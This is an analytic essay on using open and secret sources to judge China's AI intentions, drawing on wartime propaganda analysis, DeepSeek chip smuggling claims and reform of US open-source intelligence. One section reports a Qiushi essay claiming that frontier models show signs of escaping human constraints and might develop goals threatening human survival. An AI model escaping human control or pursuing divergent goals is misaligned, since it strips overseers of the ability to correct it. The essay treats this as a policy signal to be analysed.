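*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to compare pairs of Chinese AI policy directives issued between 1980 and 2024. For the Xi period, it found 1,147 cases in which one directive expanded on another, 86 in which one restricted another, and 18 outright reversals. Changes of direction appeared in 9.7 per cent of national pairs but only 1.6 per cent of provincial ones, so national documents are the better place to start looking for a change of policy. A check of ten of the classifier's results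 on newer documents found eight correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

### How often the wartime analysts were right

The best test of the method comes from the Second World War. Alexander George, one of the American analysts, later compared their inferences about Germany with captured German records, especially the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to the FBIS memo, he found in a 1959 book that 81 per cent of the inferences had been accurate.

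This success rate is impressive, but it covers only the inferences that George could score, as the CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, notes. If he could score half of them, for example, and the analysts were right about only 50 per cent of the rest, their overall success rate would be about 66 per cent. Many of the inferences also concerned what German leaders believed or expected at the time, which is easier to infer from propaganda than their next move, so the figure does not mean that analysts can predict four out of five government decisions. George (1955), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, treated working out an opponent's initiatives as a separate problem.

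In one of the book's 20 case studies, British analysts used public broadcasts to infer that Germany had a new weapon and to estimate when Germany expected to use it. In 1943 German propaganda began to promise retaliation for Allied bombing. The analysts assumed that Goebbels would not deceive the German public about an increase in German power, so they concluded that the weapon existed. They also assumed that he would not raise hopes more than about three months too early, which gave them a date between mid-January and mid-April 1944. The estimate was plausible, but Allied air raids disrupted the preparations, and the first V-1 flying bombs did not hit London until June.

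The American analysts did less well on the V-weapons, and they missed signs of German concern about North Africa before the Allies landed there in November 1942. Nobody had briefed them to look for such signs, so they kept searching for German views on a landing in northern Europe. George also recognised that a government can skip the usual propaganda before an attack to keep it a surprise. An analyst who finds no change in wording therefore can't rule out an attack.

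### The *Qiushi* essay on AI escaping control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. Its author wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

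Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who reports Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some readers may take the language as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

The warning's appearance in *Qiushi* supports Sheehan's reading, because the journal belongs to the party's Central Committee and regularly publishes Xi's speeches. But *Qiushi* names the author only as "Qing Yuan", with no title or post. This is probably a pen name, and it carries less authority than Xi's name or a minister's. The warning still carries much more authority than similar remarks elsewhere in the Chinese press. Zhang's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), for instance, is an interview in which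 Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, discusses a 20 per cent risk that AI destroys humanity. Chinese editors can print a foreign guest's opinion without suggesting that the party shares it.

A Chinese standards committee had already raised the idea in September 2024, when it published an AI safety framework that listed the possibility that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. Miailhe says that the framework's third version, published in September 2026, also names loss of control as a risk. That same month, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. The November warning differed in that it appeared in a leading party journal and its author described signs of the problem in existing models.

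The translation affects how dramatic the warning sounds. The Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* can mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay describes AI as a technology that can improve itself, which favours the stronger meaning but does not settle the question.

The omissions suggest a more cautious reading. The author quotes Xi on AI's opportunities, its "governance challenges" and the need to keep it safe and controllable, but none of those quotations mentions human extinction. The warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author wants AI to remain under human control but does not propose slowing its development, and asks governments to leave room for industry to experiment.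 The author recommends early international cooperation on climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday public services.

The essay also had a diplomatic use. It criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. An official frightened of AI could have written the warning, but so could one who mainly wanted to argue for US cooperation.

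An example with invented numbers shows how much such an essay should change an analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China's top leaders privately take the extinction risk seriously. The chance of the essay appearing is 30 per cent if they do and 15 per cent if they don't, because editors and diplomats have their own reasons to publish one. The essay should then raise the analyst's estimate to about 46 per cent, which is a substantial change but still leaves the analyst unsure.

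On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version that kept the warning word for word but dropped the proposals. The editors evidently did not regret the warning after the summit, but the repetition adds little else because it came from the same organisation. The same warning in a speech by Xi would be much stronger evidence of the leadership's views, and a binding rule that delayed a training run would be evidence of a decision.

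Trump said that the two leaders had agreed at the summit on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record is short and offers little more detail, according to jacquesthibs. Analysts should watch whether Chinese officials later repeat the American version, because the Chinese government would probably explain a commitment in more detail if it expected its ministries to carry it out.

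### Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

An adviser who knew that China's leaders feared advanced AI would still not know whether they were trying to build it. At CSET, William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang have argued from Chinese-language sources that China is seriously pursuing AGI. They say that Americans overlook much of this work by focusing on large language models, while Chinese institutes also study AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

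Some official statements and policies support this view. According to the account of an April 2023 meeting, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Beijing's city government has policies to promote AGI, and the state backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, urged the government in 2023 to give AGI the same priority that Mao's China gave to nuclear weapons and satellites.

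Others think China's leaders care mainly about practical uses. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on applying the AI that already existed. Later that month the Chinese cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer products and public services, and sets no target for building AGI. Xi had told the Politburo in April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

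Part of the disagreement is about language. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the 2023 phrase could refer to human-level AI or merely to models that can do many tasks, such as chatbots. The *Qiushi* author calls AI a "general-purpose" technology but never uses the full term for AGI, even while discussing an intelligence explosion. Counting a keyword can therefore miss discussions of AGI and include passages about something else.

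Jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These remarks are good evidence of what Chinese companies want but weaker evidence of what the party wants, because executives also speak to investors and recruits. FBIS faced a related problem in the 1980s, when Soviet media began to publish a wider range of opinions and an unusual article no longer necessarily meant a leadership dispute or a change of policy.

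A government's actions don't settle what it intends to do with AI either. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips. This could suggest that the government wasn't racing to AGI, or that it was planning for a longer race and would accept a delay to build up Huawei. An emphasis on applications could likewise reflect a lack of interest in AGI, or a shortage of the chips needed to pursue it.

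There is strong public evidence that China's government supports some AGI research and has given wider use of AI a more prominent place in national policy, but not that the leadership has ordered an all-out race. Hannas and Chang's account of the research can therefore be right alongside Schmidt and Xu's account of the priorities. Secret sources could help a great deal in determining whether leaders have secretly given one project far more money and computing power than the published plans suggest.

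### Ukraine in 2022

The usual argument for spying on leaders is that outsiders can see a government's capabilities but not its intentions. Russia's build-up around Ukraine is a good example. Commercial satellites photographed the troops and equipment, and people filmed military trains on their phones. Yet in November 2021 a European diplomat still doubted that President Vladimir Putin meant to use these forces, according to War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*.

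American and British agencies had secret intelligence about Russia's plans, and their governments released some of it. In December 2021 American officials described plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain accused Russia of planning to install a friendly government in Kyiv. This intelligence supported the judgment that Russia would attack, which it did on 24 February 2022.

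But secret information did not produce agreement. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later admitted that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. They were right about the cost, but Putin invaded anyway. Some outside analysts considered a large war likely. They could point to the Russian forces, Putin's July 2021 essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people, and Russia's demands on NATO, though by January 2022 they could also read the American disclosures.

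The American government's good access revealed Putin's preparations to invade much earlier than his decision to do so. For months, officials said that he was preparing but might not have made a final decision. President Joe Biden did not say he was convinced Putin had decided until 18 February, six days before the attack.

### India in 1998

India's 1998 nuclear tests show that intentions are not always hidden. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) promised in its election manifesto that year to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and it took power in March at the head of a coalition. On 11 May India tested three nuclear devices, and American intelligence agencies were as surprised as everyone else.

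American officials had reasons to discount the manifesto. Parties often drop their promises in office, India had not tested a device since 1974, and Indian officials suggested that the new government would review its policy first. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who investigated the failure for the CIA, also blamed a widespread assumption that the BJP would behave as Americans would. Washington thought a test would not be worth the sanctions, but the BJP believed it would bring security and national prestige.

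The manifesto revealed the aim, but only a few people in India knew about the order to test or the date, and Jeremiah found American human intelligence to be weak. Satellites might have detected the preparations, as they had in 1995, when the United States pressed India to stop. Indian engineers had learned from that episode what the satellites could see, and in 1998 they hid their work better.

A source close to the prime minister could therefore have given Washington a date. But even without secret information, officials who took the manifesto seriously would have had good reason to watch the test site more closely. In both Ukraine and India, people went wrong partly because they assumed a foreign leader would weigh the consequences as they did. People could make the same mistake with AI. An American who sees AGI as the greatest prize in history may assume that Xi does too, while one who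 considers it a fantasy may ignore Chinese officials who say they want it.

### What a spy could learn about AI plans

The most useful secret document about China's AI plans might be an internal order with a budget. It could show whether officials mean human-level AI when they write *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It could also show which laboratory is to build it, how many chips the laboratory will receive and by when. An intercepted call about moving 100,000 chips to a single project would show that someone was carrying out a decision.

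An agent could also report how officials talk about risk in private. If they repeated the *Qiushi* warning in meetings with no foreigners present, and spent money on the problem, the warning would be less likely to have been made for diplomatic reasons. The analyst would still need to know whose meetings the agent attended, because a safety official may worry a great deal about losing control of AI and have no influence over Xi.

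None of this would reveal a decision that China's leaders had not yet taken. Suppose that an agency has every document and hears every conversation. It learns that they would probably restrict their best models after a serious AI accident, with a chance of 80 per cent, and would otherwise do so with a chance of only 10 per cent. If the chance of an accident next year is 20 per cent, then:

chance of restrictions = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24 per cent

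The agency knows everything the leaders know, and its best estimate is still 24 per cent. More spying cannot improve it, because the outcome depends on whether an accident happens and on a choice the leaders themselves can't yet predict. But the agency now knows to watch for an accident. If one occurs, it can raise its estimate to 80 per cent that day, while an analyst without the documents may still be waiting for an official announcement.

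Acting on intelligence about a government's plans can also change those plans. In February 2022 the United States said that Russia was planning a fake video to justify an invasion. War on the Rocks points out that if no such video appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the report was wrong or Russia had dropped the idea after being exposed. If a government publicly revealed a Chinese plan to restrict AI models, or to race ahead with them, its own analysts could face the same problem.

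## Weighing secret reports against public evidence

An agency that receives a secret report about another country's AI has to decide how far to believe it. Outsiders face the same problem when part of such a report reaches the press, usually without the name of the person it came from. American analysts work under a directive which, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, requires them to describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty and separate intelligence from assumptions. Five checks cover most of this:

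1. Trace the report to its origin. Somebody saw the document or heard the conversation, and everyone else is repeating it.
2. Find out whether the sources are independent. Two agents who both heard a story from the same engineer count as one source.
3. Ask who gains if people believe it. A motive doesn't make a report false, but it does make a false report more likely.
4. Write down what would refute it before looking for more evidence. Otherwise it is easy to explain away whatever turns up.
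5. Record probability and confidence separately.

Two analysts might both put the chance that a company holds banned chips at 60 per cent, one after reading a year of shipping records and the other after hearing a rumour. A single new document could change the second analyst's mind completely. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate. In survey experiments with 223 national security officials, they found that each part had its own effect on how officials judged high-stakes decisions. Probability and confidence can't be separated entirely, since an analyst who is 99 per cent sure of something can't sensibly have low confidence in it.

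NATO forces grade reports with a code that British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. A letter from A to E rates the source's past record, and a number from 1 to 5 rates how likely the information is to be true. An A5 report is an improbable claim from a completely reliable source, and an E1 report comes from an unreliable source, but other sources have confirmed it. A new source gets an F because nobody can judge its record yet. Graders should choose the letter and number separately, but Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1 or B2.

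### Counting one source twice

Suppose public evidence puts the chance that a company has smuggled chips at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A source would report the smuggling 60 per cent of the time if it had happened and 15 per cent of the time if it hadn't, so a report is four times as likely if the claim is true. With *n* independent reports:

odds after the reports = odds before × 4ⁿ

One report raises the estimate to 50 per cent, and two raise it to 80 per cent. But if the second source is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 50.

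| Where the second report came from | Estimate after both reports |
|---|---|
| It repeats the first | 50% |
| There is an even chance that it repeats the first | about 58% |
| It comes from a separate source | 80% |

In the middle case, with an even chance of copying, the second report would appear 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 57.5 per cent if it were false. The report is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true, so the possibility of copying has removed most of its value as evidence.

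Secrecy makes this mistake harder to catch. Agencies hide their agents' names even from most of their own analysts, so two agencies could receive reports from the same person under different code names.

### How a secret label affects people's judgment

People may also give a report too much credit because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

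The second experiment used two real American policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret* that people rated the quality of "secret" information at 7.46 on average and "public" information at 6.93, on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference, about 5 per cent of the scale, could tip a close decision but wouldn't make a terrible paper look good.

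In the third experiment, people read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), people who thought the memo had been secret found it more accurate and thought the council had acted more wisely. A reader who commented on Richey's article reported a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between people's ratings of the information and of the decision. Those figures imply only about 50 participants, assuming an ordinary two-sided test.

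Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran known for his work on analysts' mental errors, objected in the same discussion that nobody can call a preference for secret information a bias without showing that public information is more likely to be correct. His objection has some force, because a person who knows nothing about fighter jets might reasonably guess that officials write more frankly in private. The experiments show that the label raises people's ratings, but not that it raises them too far. An analyst who can check the content itself has less reason to rely on the label.

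Secrecy can also reduce trust. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 2,500 Americans, on beliefs about the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which conspiracy theorists blame on a navy missile (Dartmouth, 2016). Documents supporting the official explanation reduced belief in the conspiracy, but the same documents with some passages blacked out had less effect or none. These results may differ from those of Travers and colleagues because Travers's participants could read all of the supposedly secret material, while Nyhan's could see that some was still being withheld. Someone reading an official's unexplained claim about Chinese chips is more like Nyhan's participants.

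Analysts might react differently from the public. A 2021 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, describes the agencies' strong preference for classified information, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. This is an observation about the agencies' culture, not an experimental result.

A more recent pair of experiments compared 74 Canadian and British analysts with 175 other people from Canada and the United States. The researchers described every piece of information as top secret and gave only its NATO grades, so the results show how people use the grades but not what effect the secret label has. Both groups gave higher ratings to better-graded information, but the grades affected the analysts about twice as strongly. The effect size for source reliability was 0.51 for the analysts and 0.27 for the others, and for information credibility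 it was 0.48 and 0.26.

The analysts also rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information but less likely to be accurate, apparently because the word "trustworthy" made them think about the source instead of the claim. Officials should therefore ask analysts how likely a report is to be true, not whether they trust it.

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

On 10 December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said that the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, and that the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after server companies had inspected the chips. Nvidia said it had seen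 no evidence of such a scheme and called it far-fetched.

In February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official declined to say how the government knew.

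Arab News and Deccan Herald both ran the same Reuters story, citing one official. The Information's article may or may not add a second origin, because the official could have been one of its sources or seen the same intelligence as they had. In the invented example above, counting the three articles as independent reports would give 94 per cent, when the right answer could be as low as 50.

The location and the expected cover-up were new. A government official's willingness to make the claim was also new, and it suggests, but doesn't prove, that there was classified evidence for it. The official also said that DeepSeek had probably learned from American companies' models, but this added little because OpenAI and Anthropic had already made the same accusation.

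Officials had reasons both to spread the claim and to keep it quiet. Trump had agreed in December to let Chinese companies buy the less powerful H200, but shipments had stalled, and Saif Khan, a former Biden official, argued that the smuggled Blackwells showed how badly China needed the H200s. An official who wanted to block the sales would therefore have had a reason to talk to Reuters. But the story also embarrassed the administration, because its export controls had apparently failed.

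The claim was also hard to refute. If DeepSeek removed the technical signs, as the official predicted, a search of the finished model would find nothing whether or not the story was true. Satellites wouldn't help much. The company would need about 1,900 Blackwells, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, to complete in 60 days the amount of training that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those chips and their servers would use about 4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which analysts can reliably recognise a data centre from above. They would also fit easily inside a larger building full of Huawei chips, like the one DeepSeek reportedly planned for Inner Mongolia.

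Public evidence from November 2026 supports part of the story. The signs of Blackwells in Chinese AI models that Outlook India reported make it more likely that Chinese developers were using them. Bloomberg also found a Blackwell rack in Chinese loan records. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, and had given its serial number (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*). Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

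The serial number is better evidence than the official's statement in that other people can check it. But The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) identifies the rack as a GB300 NVL72, which has 72 chips. If these chips are about as fast as the B200, training V4 Pro on the rack would take more than four years. The rack was also in Shanghai, at a site linked to the cloud company Megaspeed, not in Inner Mongolia.

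| Part of the story | Who made the claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells reached China | The Information's sources and the official | Strong public evidence |
| DeepSeek trained its model on them | The Information's sources and the official | More plausible, still disputed |
| They came from dismantled data centres abroad | The Information's sources | The Shanghai rack doesn't settle it |
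| They were in Inner Mongolia | The official | The Shanghai rack doesn't settle it |

An analyst could therefore reasonably judge that DeepSeek probably used Blackwell chips, but with low confidence. An invoice, or a serial number from one of DeepSeek's own racks, would justify much more confidence.

### Curveball and the Iraqi laboratories

Agents can also fool the agencies they work for. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans gave nearly 100 of his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which knew him as Curveball, but they didn't let American officers question him before the war.

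In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them, and cited four human sources. After the invasion, searchers found no such laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had relied almost entirely on an informant code-named Curveball for the claim. He told The Guardian in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

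The agencies had warning signs. Curveball wanted asylum, which gave him a reason to seem important. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another of Powell's four sources a fabricator in May 2002, but Powell still used that source nine months later. Satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball said the trucks drove into a building. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites, rather than treating it as evidence against him.

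Late corrections may have little effect. In experiments, analysts who had a lot to read were less likely to change their conclusions after learning something new about a source's reliability.

Even a small chance of fabrication matters. The agent in the power company, from the earlier example, had a 60 per cent chance of reporting a hidden AI facility if it existed and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one by mistake. Now suppose there is some chance *f* that the agent is a fabricator who always reports a facility, because that is what the agency pays for. A report is then more likely if the facility exists by a factor of:

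(0.60 × (1 − f) + f) / (0.05 × (1 − f) + f)

With no chance of fabrication, the likelihood ratio is 12, and a report raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 57 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of fabrication, the ratio is about 4.4, and the estimate rises to 33 per cent. The official in that example would act above 50 per cent, so even a 2 per cent chance of fabrication would change the decision.

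### Staged evidence in public sources

Public evidence can be false too. On 18 February 2022, six days before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leader of the Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk posted a video announcing an urgent evacuation. The file's metadata showed that the video was made two days earlier, before the supposed emergency. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) describes American and British warnings about staged pretexts for war, and the video fitted those warnings. In this case, outsiders could use a public file to check the kind of warning that had come from secret sources.

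Governments choose which intelligence to release. NATO StratCom COE's *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025) lists deterrence, cohesion and assigning blame among the aims of such releases. An accurate report can still mislead if the government has withheld another that contradicts it.

An analyst of AI should consider how hard a false clue would have been to produce. A company can post a fake job advertisement for almost nothing. Running the cooling towers of an empty data centre costs more, though a government might pay for it. A high score on somebody else's private test is harder still to fake, because getting one takes either a capable model or access to the questions. Hiding a capability is much easier, since a company can keep its best model to itself.

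People who make false material also often put a respected name on it. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility as a double-edged sword*, study disinformation falsely attributed to reputable sources. For example, somebody could circulate a fake CAISI evaluation with alarming scores for a Chinese model. An analyst could check whether it was real by looking for it on CAISI's website. Even if 500 accounts had shared it, they would all be repeating one document.

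### Whether AI will make human sources more valuable

AI makes all these deceptions easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that this will make human agents more important. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and the views are the author's own. In one example, a government hides its important phone calls by generating ten convincing fake calls for every real one. Eavesdroppers can hear all the calls but can't tell which are real. A human agent might know which calls took place, even without knowing what anyone said.

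The agent would have to be very accurate, however. Suppose there are 100 real calls and 1,000 fakes, and the agent classifies 90 per cent of each correctly. The agent marks 90 real calls and 100 fakes as real, so a call marked as real has a 47 per cent chance of being real, up from 9 per cent without the agent. An agent who is right 70 per cent of the time would raise the chance to only 19 per cent. Most agents would also know about very few of the calls.

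Mulligan acknowledges that AI will help fabricators as well. An agent could give a model on a private computer the names of colleagues, details of their work and some old reports, and get back a plausible new story. Convincing forged documents used to require the help of an intelligence service, but now anyone can make them. Mulligan worries that many case officers, who recruit and run agents, wouldn't recognise the technical terms used in AI, so AI secrets may be especially easy to fake. An officer might accept an invented training log that an engineer would reject.

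Agencies could use AI to check whether their agents are lying. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 agents were fabricators, even a system that was 98 per cent accurate would catch 49 of them and wrongly accuse 19 honest agents.

Human sources gain from this only if AI makes intercepted messages less reliable faster than it does agents' reports, and Mulligan doesn't measure either. The argument is strongest for information that leaves few other traces, such as leaders' intentions or files on computers with no network connection. It is weaker for chips and data centres, because a server rack with a serial number is harder to fake than a phone call.

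Mulligan also points out that meeting an agent in person, or using a traditional dead drop, gives an officer more confidence that a message comes from the agent. The message can still be false, as Curveball's claims were, even though German officers questioned him face to face for well over a year.

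## Choosing who should do open-source analysis

To tell the presidential adviser whether a Chinese company could match the best American models within a year, analysts have to study the American models as well as China. The US intelligence agencies hold the secret reports, but they are not well placed to study American models. A government can give open-source analysis to a unit inside an intelligence agency, a separate open-source agency or a civilian government centre, or it can rely on independent bodies such as think tanks and newsletters.

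| Arrangement | Access to cleared officials | Technical staff | Speed | Independence | Freedom to compare foreign and domestic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an intelligence agency | Daily | Need security clearances | Fast once assigned | Low, because its bosses also run secret collection | Limited |
| Separate open-source agency | Good | Most could work without clearances | Years to set up, then fast | Higher, but still part of the intelligence community | Limited |
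| Civilian government centre | Through a few cleared staff | Easier to hire | Days to weeks | Open to political pressure | Free |
| Independent body | Mostly informal | Easiest to hire | Fast on subjects it chooses | Depends on funders or customers | Free |

### Inside the intelligence agencies

The United States has mostly used the first arrangement. FBIS, the wartime broadcast-monitoring service, joined the CIA in 1947. It became the Open Source Center in 2005 and the Open Source Enterprise in 2015. The CIA's director formally oversees open-source work across all 18 intelligence organisations, some of which also have their own open-source units.

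Until the end of 2013, anyone could subscribe to many of the service's translations. Cheng (2020) complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that the service's material was by then available only on computers approved by the US government. A university researcher may therefore have to translate a Chinese article that taxpayers have already paid to translate. An article in War on the Rocks proposes reviving the public service through a body such as the Library of Congress.

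Britain put similar work inside a public broadcaster. BBC Monitoring has followed foreign media since 1939 and shares material with its American counterpart. The British government stopped funding it directly in 2013, and in 2016 the BBC announced plans to cut almost 100 of the service's British jobs, over the objections of Parliament's defence committee. A government that relies on another organisation's analysts can lose them through a budget decision made for other reasons.

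*Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) describes a CIA roundtable where about two dozen practitioners discussed what to do next. The organisers asked the speakers to argue forcefully, so some positions may be more extreme than the speakers' own views.

Emily Harding of CSIS argued for strengthening the existing units. Their staff have clearances, so they can see which questions secret sources have already answered and avoid accidentally disturbing a clandestine operation. Each agency can also fit the work to its own needs. A military unit may want to know where a drone factory is, while the president's analysts want to know whether China is serious about AGI.

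The main drawback is the low status of open-source work. One participant said that colleagues treat open-source officers as "second-class citizens" and dismiss their work as clipping newspapers. Another pointed out that templates for the president's daily brief have room for only a few sources and favour reports that an agency has formally issued, so a secret report gets listed while a dozen public ones may be left out. Jason Barrett, who coordinated open-source work at ODNI, called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for the open-source budget, though he accepted that agencies may have recorded some spending under other headings.

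Barrett thought that open sources could meet 60 to 70 per cent of American intelligence requirements, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency's open-source unit suggested 80 per cent. Both ran open-source programmes, so had reason to favour a high figure. These percentages also give every requirement equal weight. An agency could answer eight out of ten questions about a Chinese AI company from its papers and released models, but the other two, such as what its unreleased model can do and who has ordered a copy, might matter more.

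### A separate open-source agency

William Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, argued for a new agency. It would need 2,000 to 3,000 people and more than $1 billion, and most of its staff would work without clearances. Its director would rank with the heads of the other agencies and could approve or block their open-source projects. The agency would buy data once for everybody and only gradually begin to write its own assessments.

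Usher works for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit chaired by Eric Schmidt. In 2022 SCSP's *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* called for a dedicated open-source organisation and a separate National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center to follow economic, financial and technological developments. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) suggested starting with a public-private partnership and working towards the dedicated organisation. Kristin Wood, a former CIA officer, proposed such a partnership at the roundtable. She thought $20 million might be enough to run it at first, but its members would still have to collect the data, and someone would have to pay for much of it.

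Harding objected that a new agency would cause years of disruption and would be no more likely than the existing units to get enough money or authority. Other agencies would also lose some control over their own work. The promised savings are doubtful too. Randy Nixon, the head of the Open Source Enterprise, said that earlier attempts to lower prices by buying data centrally had achieved little, and that his organisation already couldn't afford all the commercial data that the agencies wanted. A new agency wouldn't necessarily make open-source work cheaper, though such work may still cost far less than spying, as IARPA's comparison suggested.

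Sam Gordy, who runs the American business of the defence intelligence company Janes, wanted to leave nearly all open-source work to private firms. Firms can hire people quickly when a crisis begins, so the government needn't keep a large staff for every country. Other participants worried that a foreign government might arrest a firm's local contributors as spies. Agencies that gave up most of their own open-source experts would also have fewer people who could judge a firm's reports.

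Gordy's company sells this kind of analysis, as do some of the firms lobbying Congress for more open-source intelligence. Their arguments may still be right, but an official should ask these companies for examples of what they have found before accepting their estimates of what they could save.

The participants also disagreed about secrecy. The government has to tell uncleared analysts what to look for, which could reveal what it wants to know. One participant joked that anybody could guess the official list of intelligence priorities in about ten minutes. This is probably true of broad subjects such as Chinese AI, but not of details such as which chip broker an analyst looked up yesterday.

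Secrecy is a problem for the existing units as well. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the two organisations had discovered a breach of a system for open-source analysis. A person familiar with the breach said it had exposed no classified information. But Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress explained that an intruder who sees analysts' searches can learn their priorities and blind spots. Such systems are also hard to protect, because analysts need them connected to the public internet.

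### The state of American reform

Congress has considered smaller changes than a new agency. In 2025 the House intelligence committee's annual bill would have required each agency to appoint a senior official for open-source work. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* (2025) reported that data companies and former officials supported the measures, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, wanted an exemption. An unnamed Senate aide said the whole Defense Department opposed them.

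The provisions did not survive negotiations with the Senate. They may still have some effect, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* orders agencies to follow the directions in both committees' reports, which could include some on open-source work.

The House committee tried again in July 2026. Its new bill would make the director of national intelligence tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source work and how many people do it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill would also require a study of how AI could help, and it would seek to improve sharing between agencies. The demand for figures is modest but useful, because Congress can hardly judge whether a billion-dollar agency would be an improvement without knowing what the present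 units cost. The Senate committee approved its own bill in May, so the House provisions again have to get through negotiations between the two chambers.

### A civilian centre

In *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a memo for CSET, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues propose moving open-source analysis out of the intelligence agencies altogether. The new centre would be as independent as the National Science Foundation, which funds American research. It would study science and technology around the world and help officials decide what research to fund and whom to collaborate with, and identify where technology is leaking abroad.

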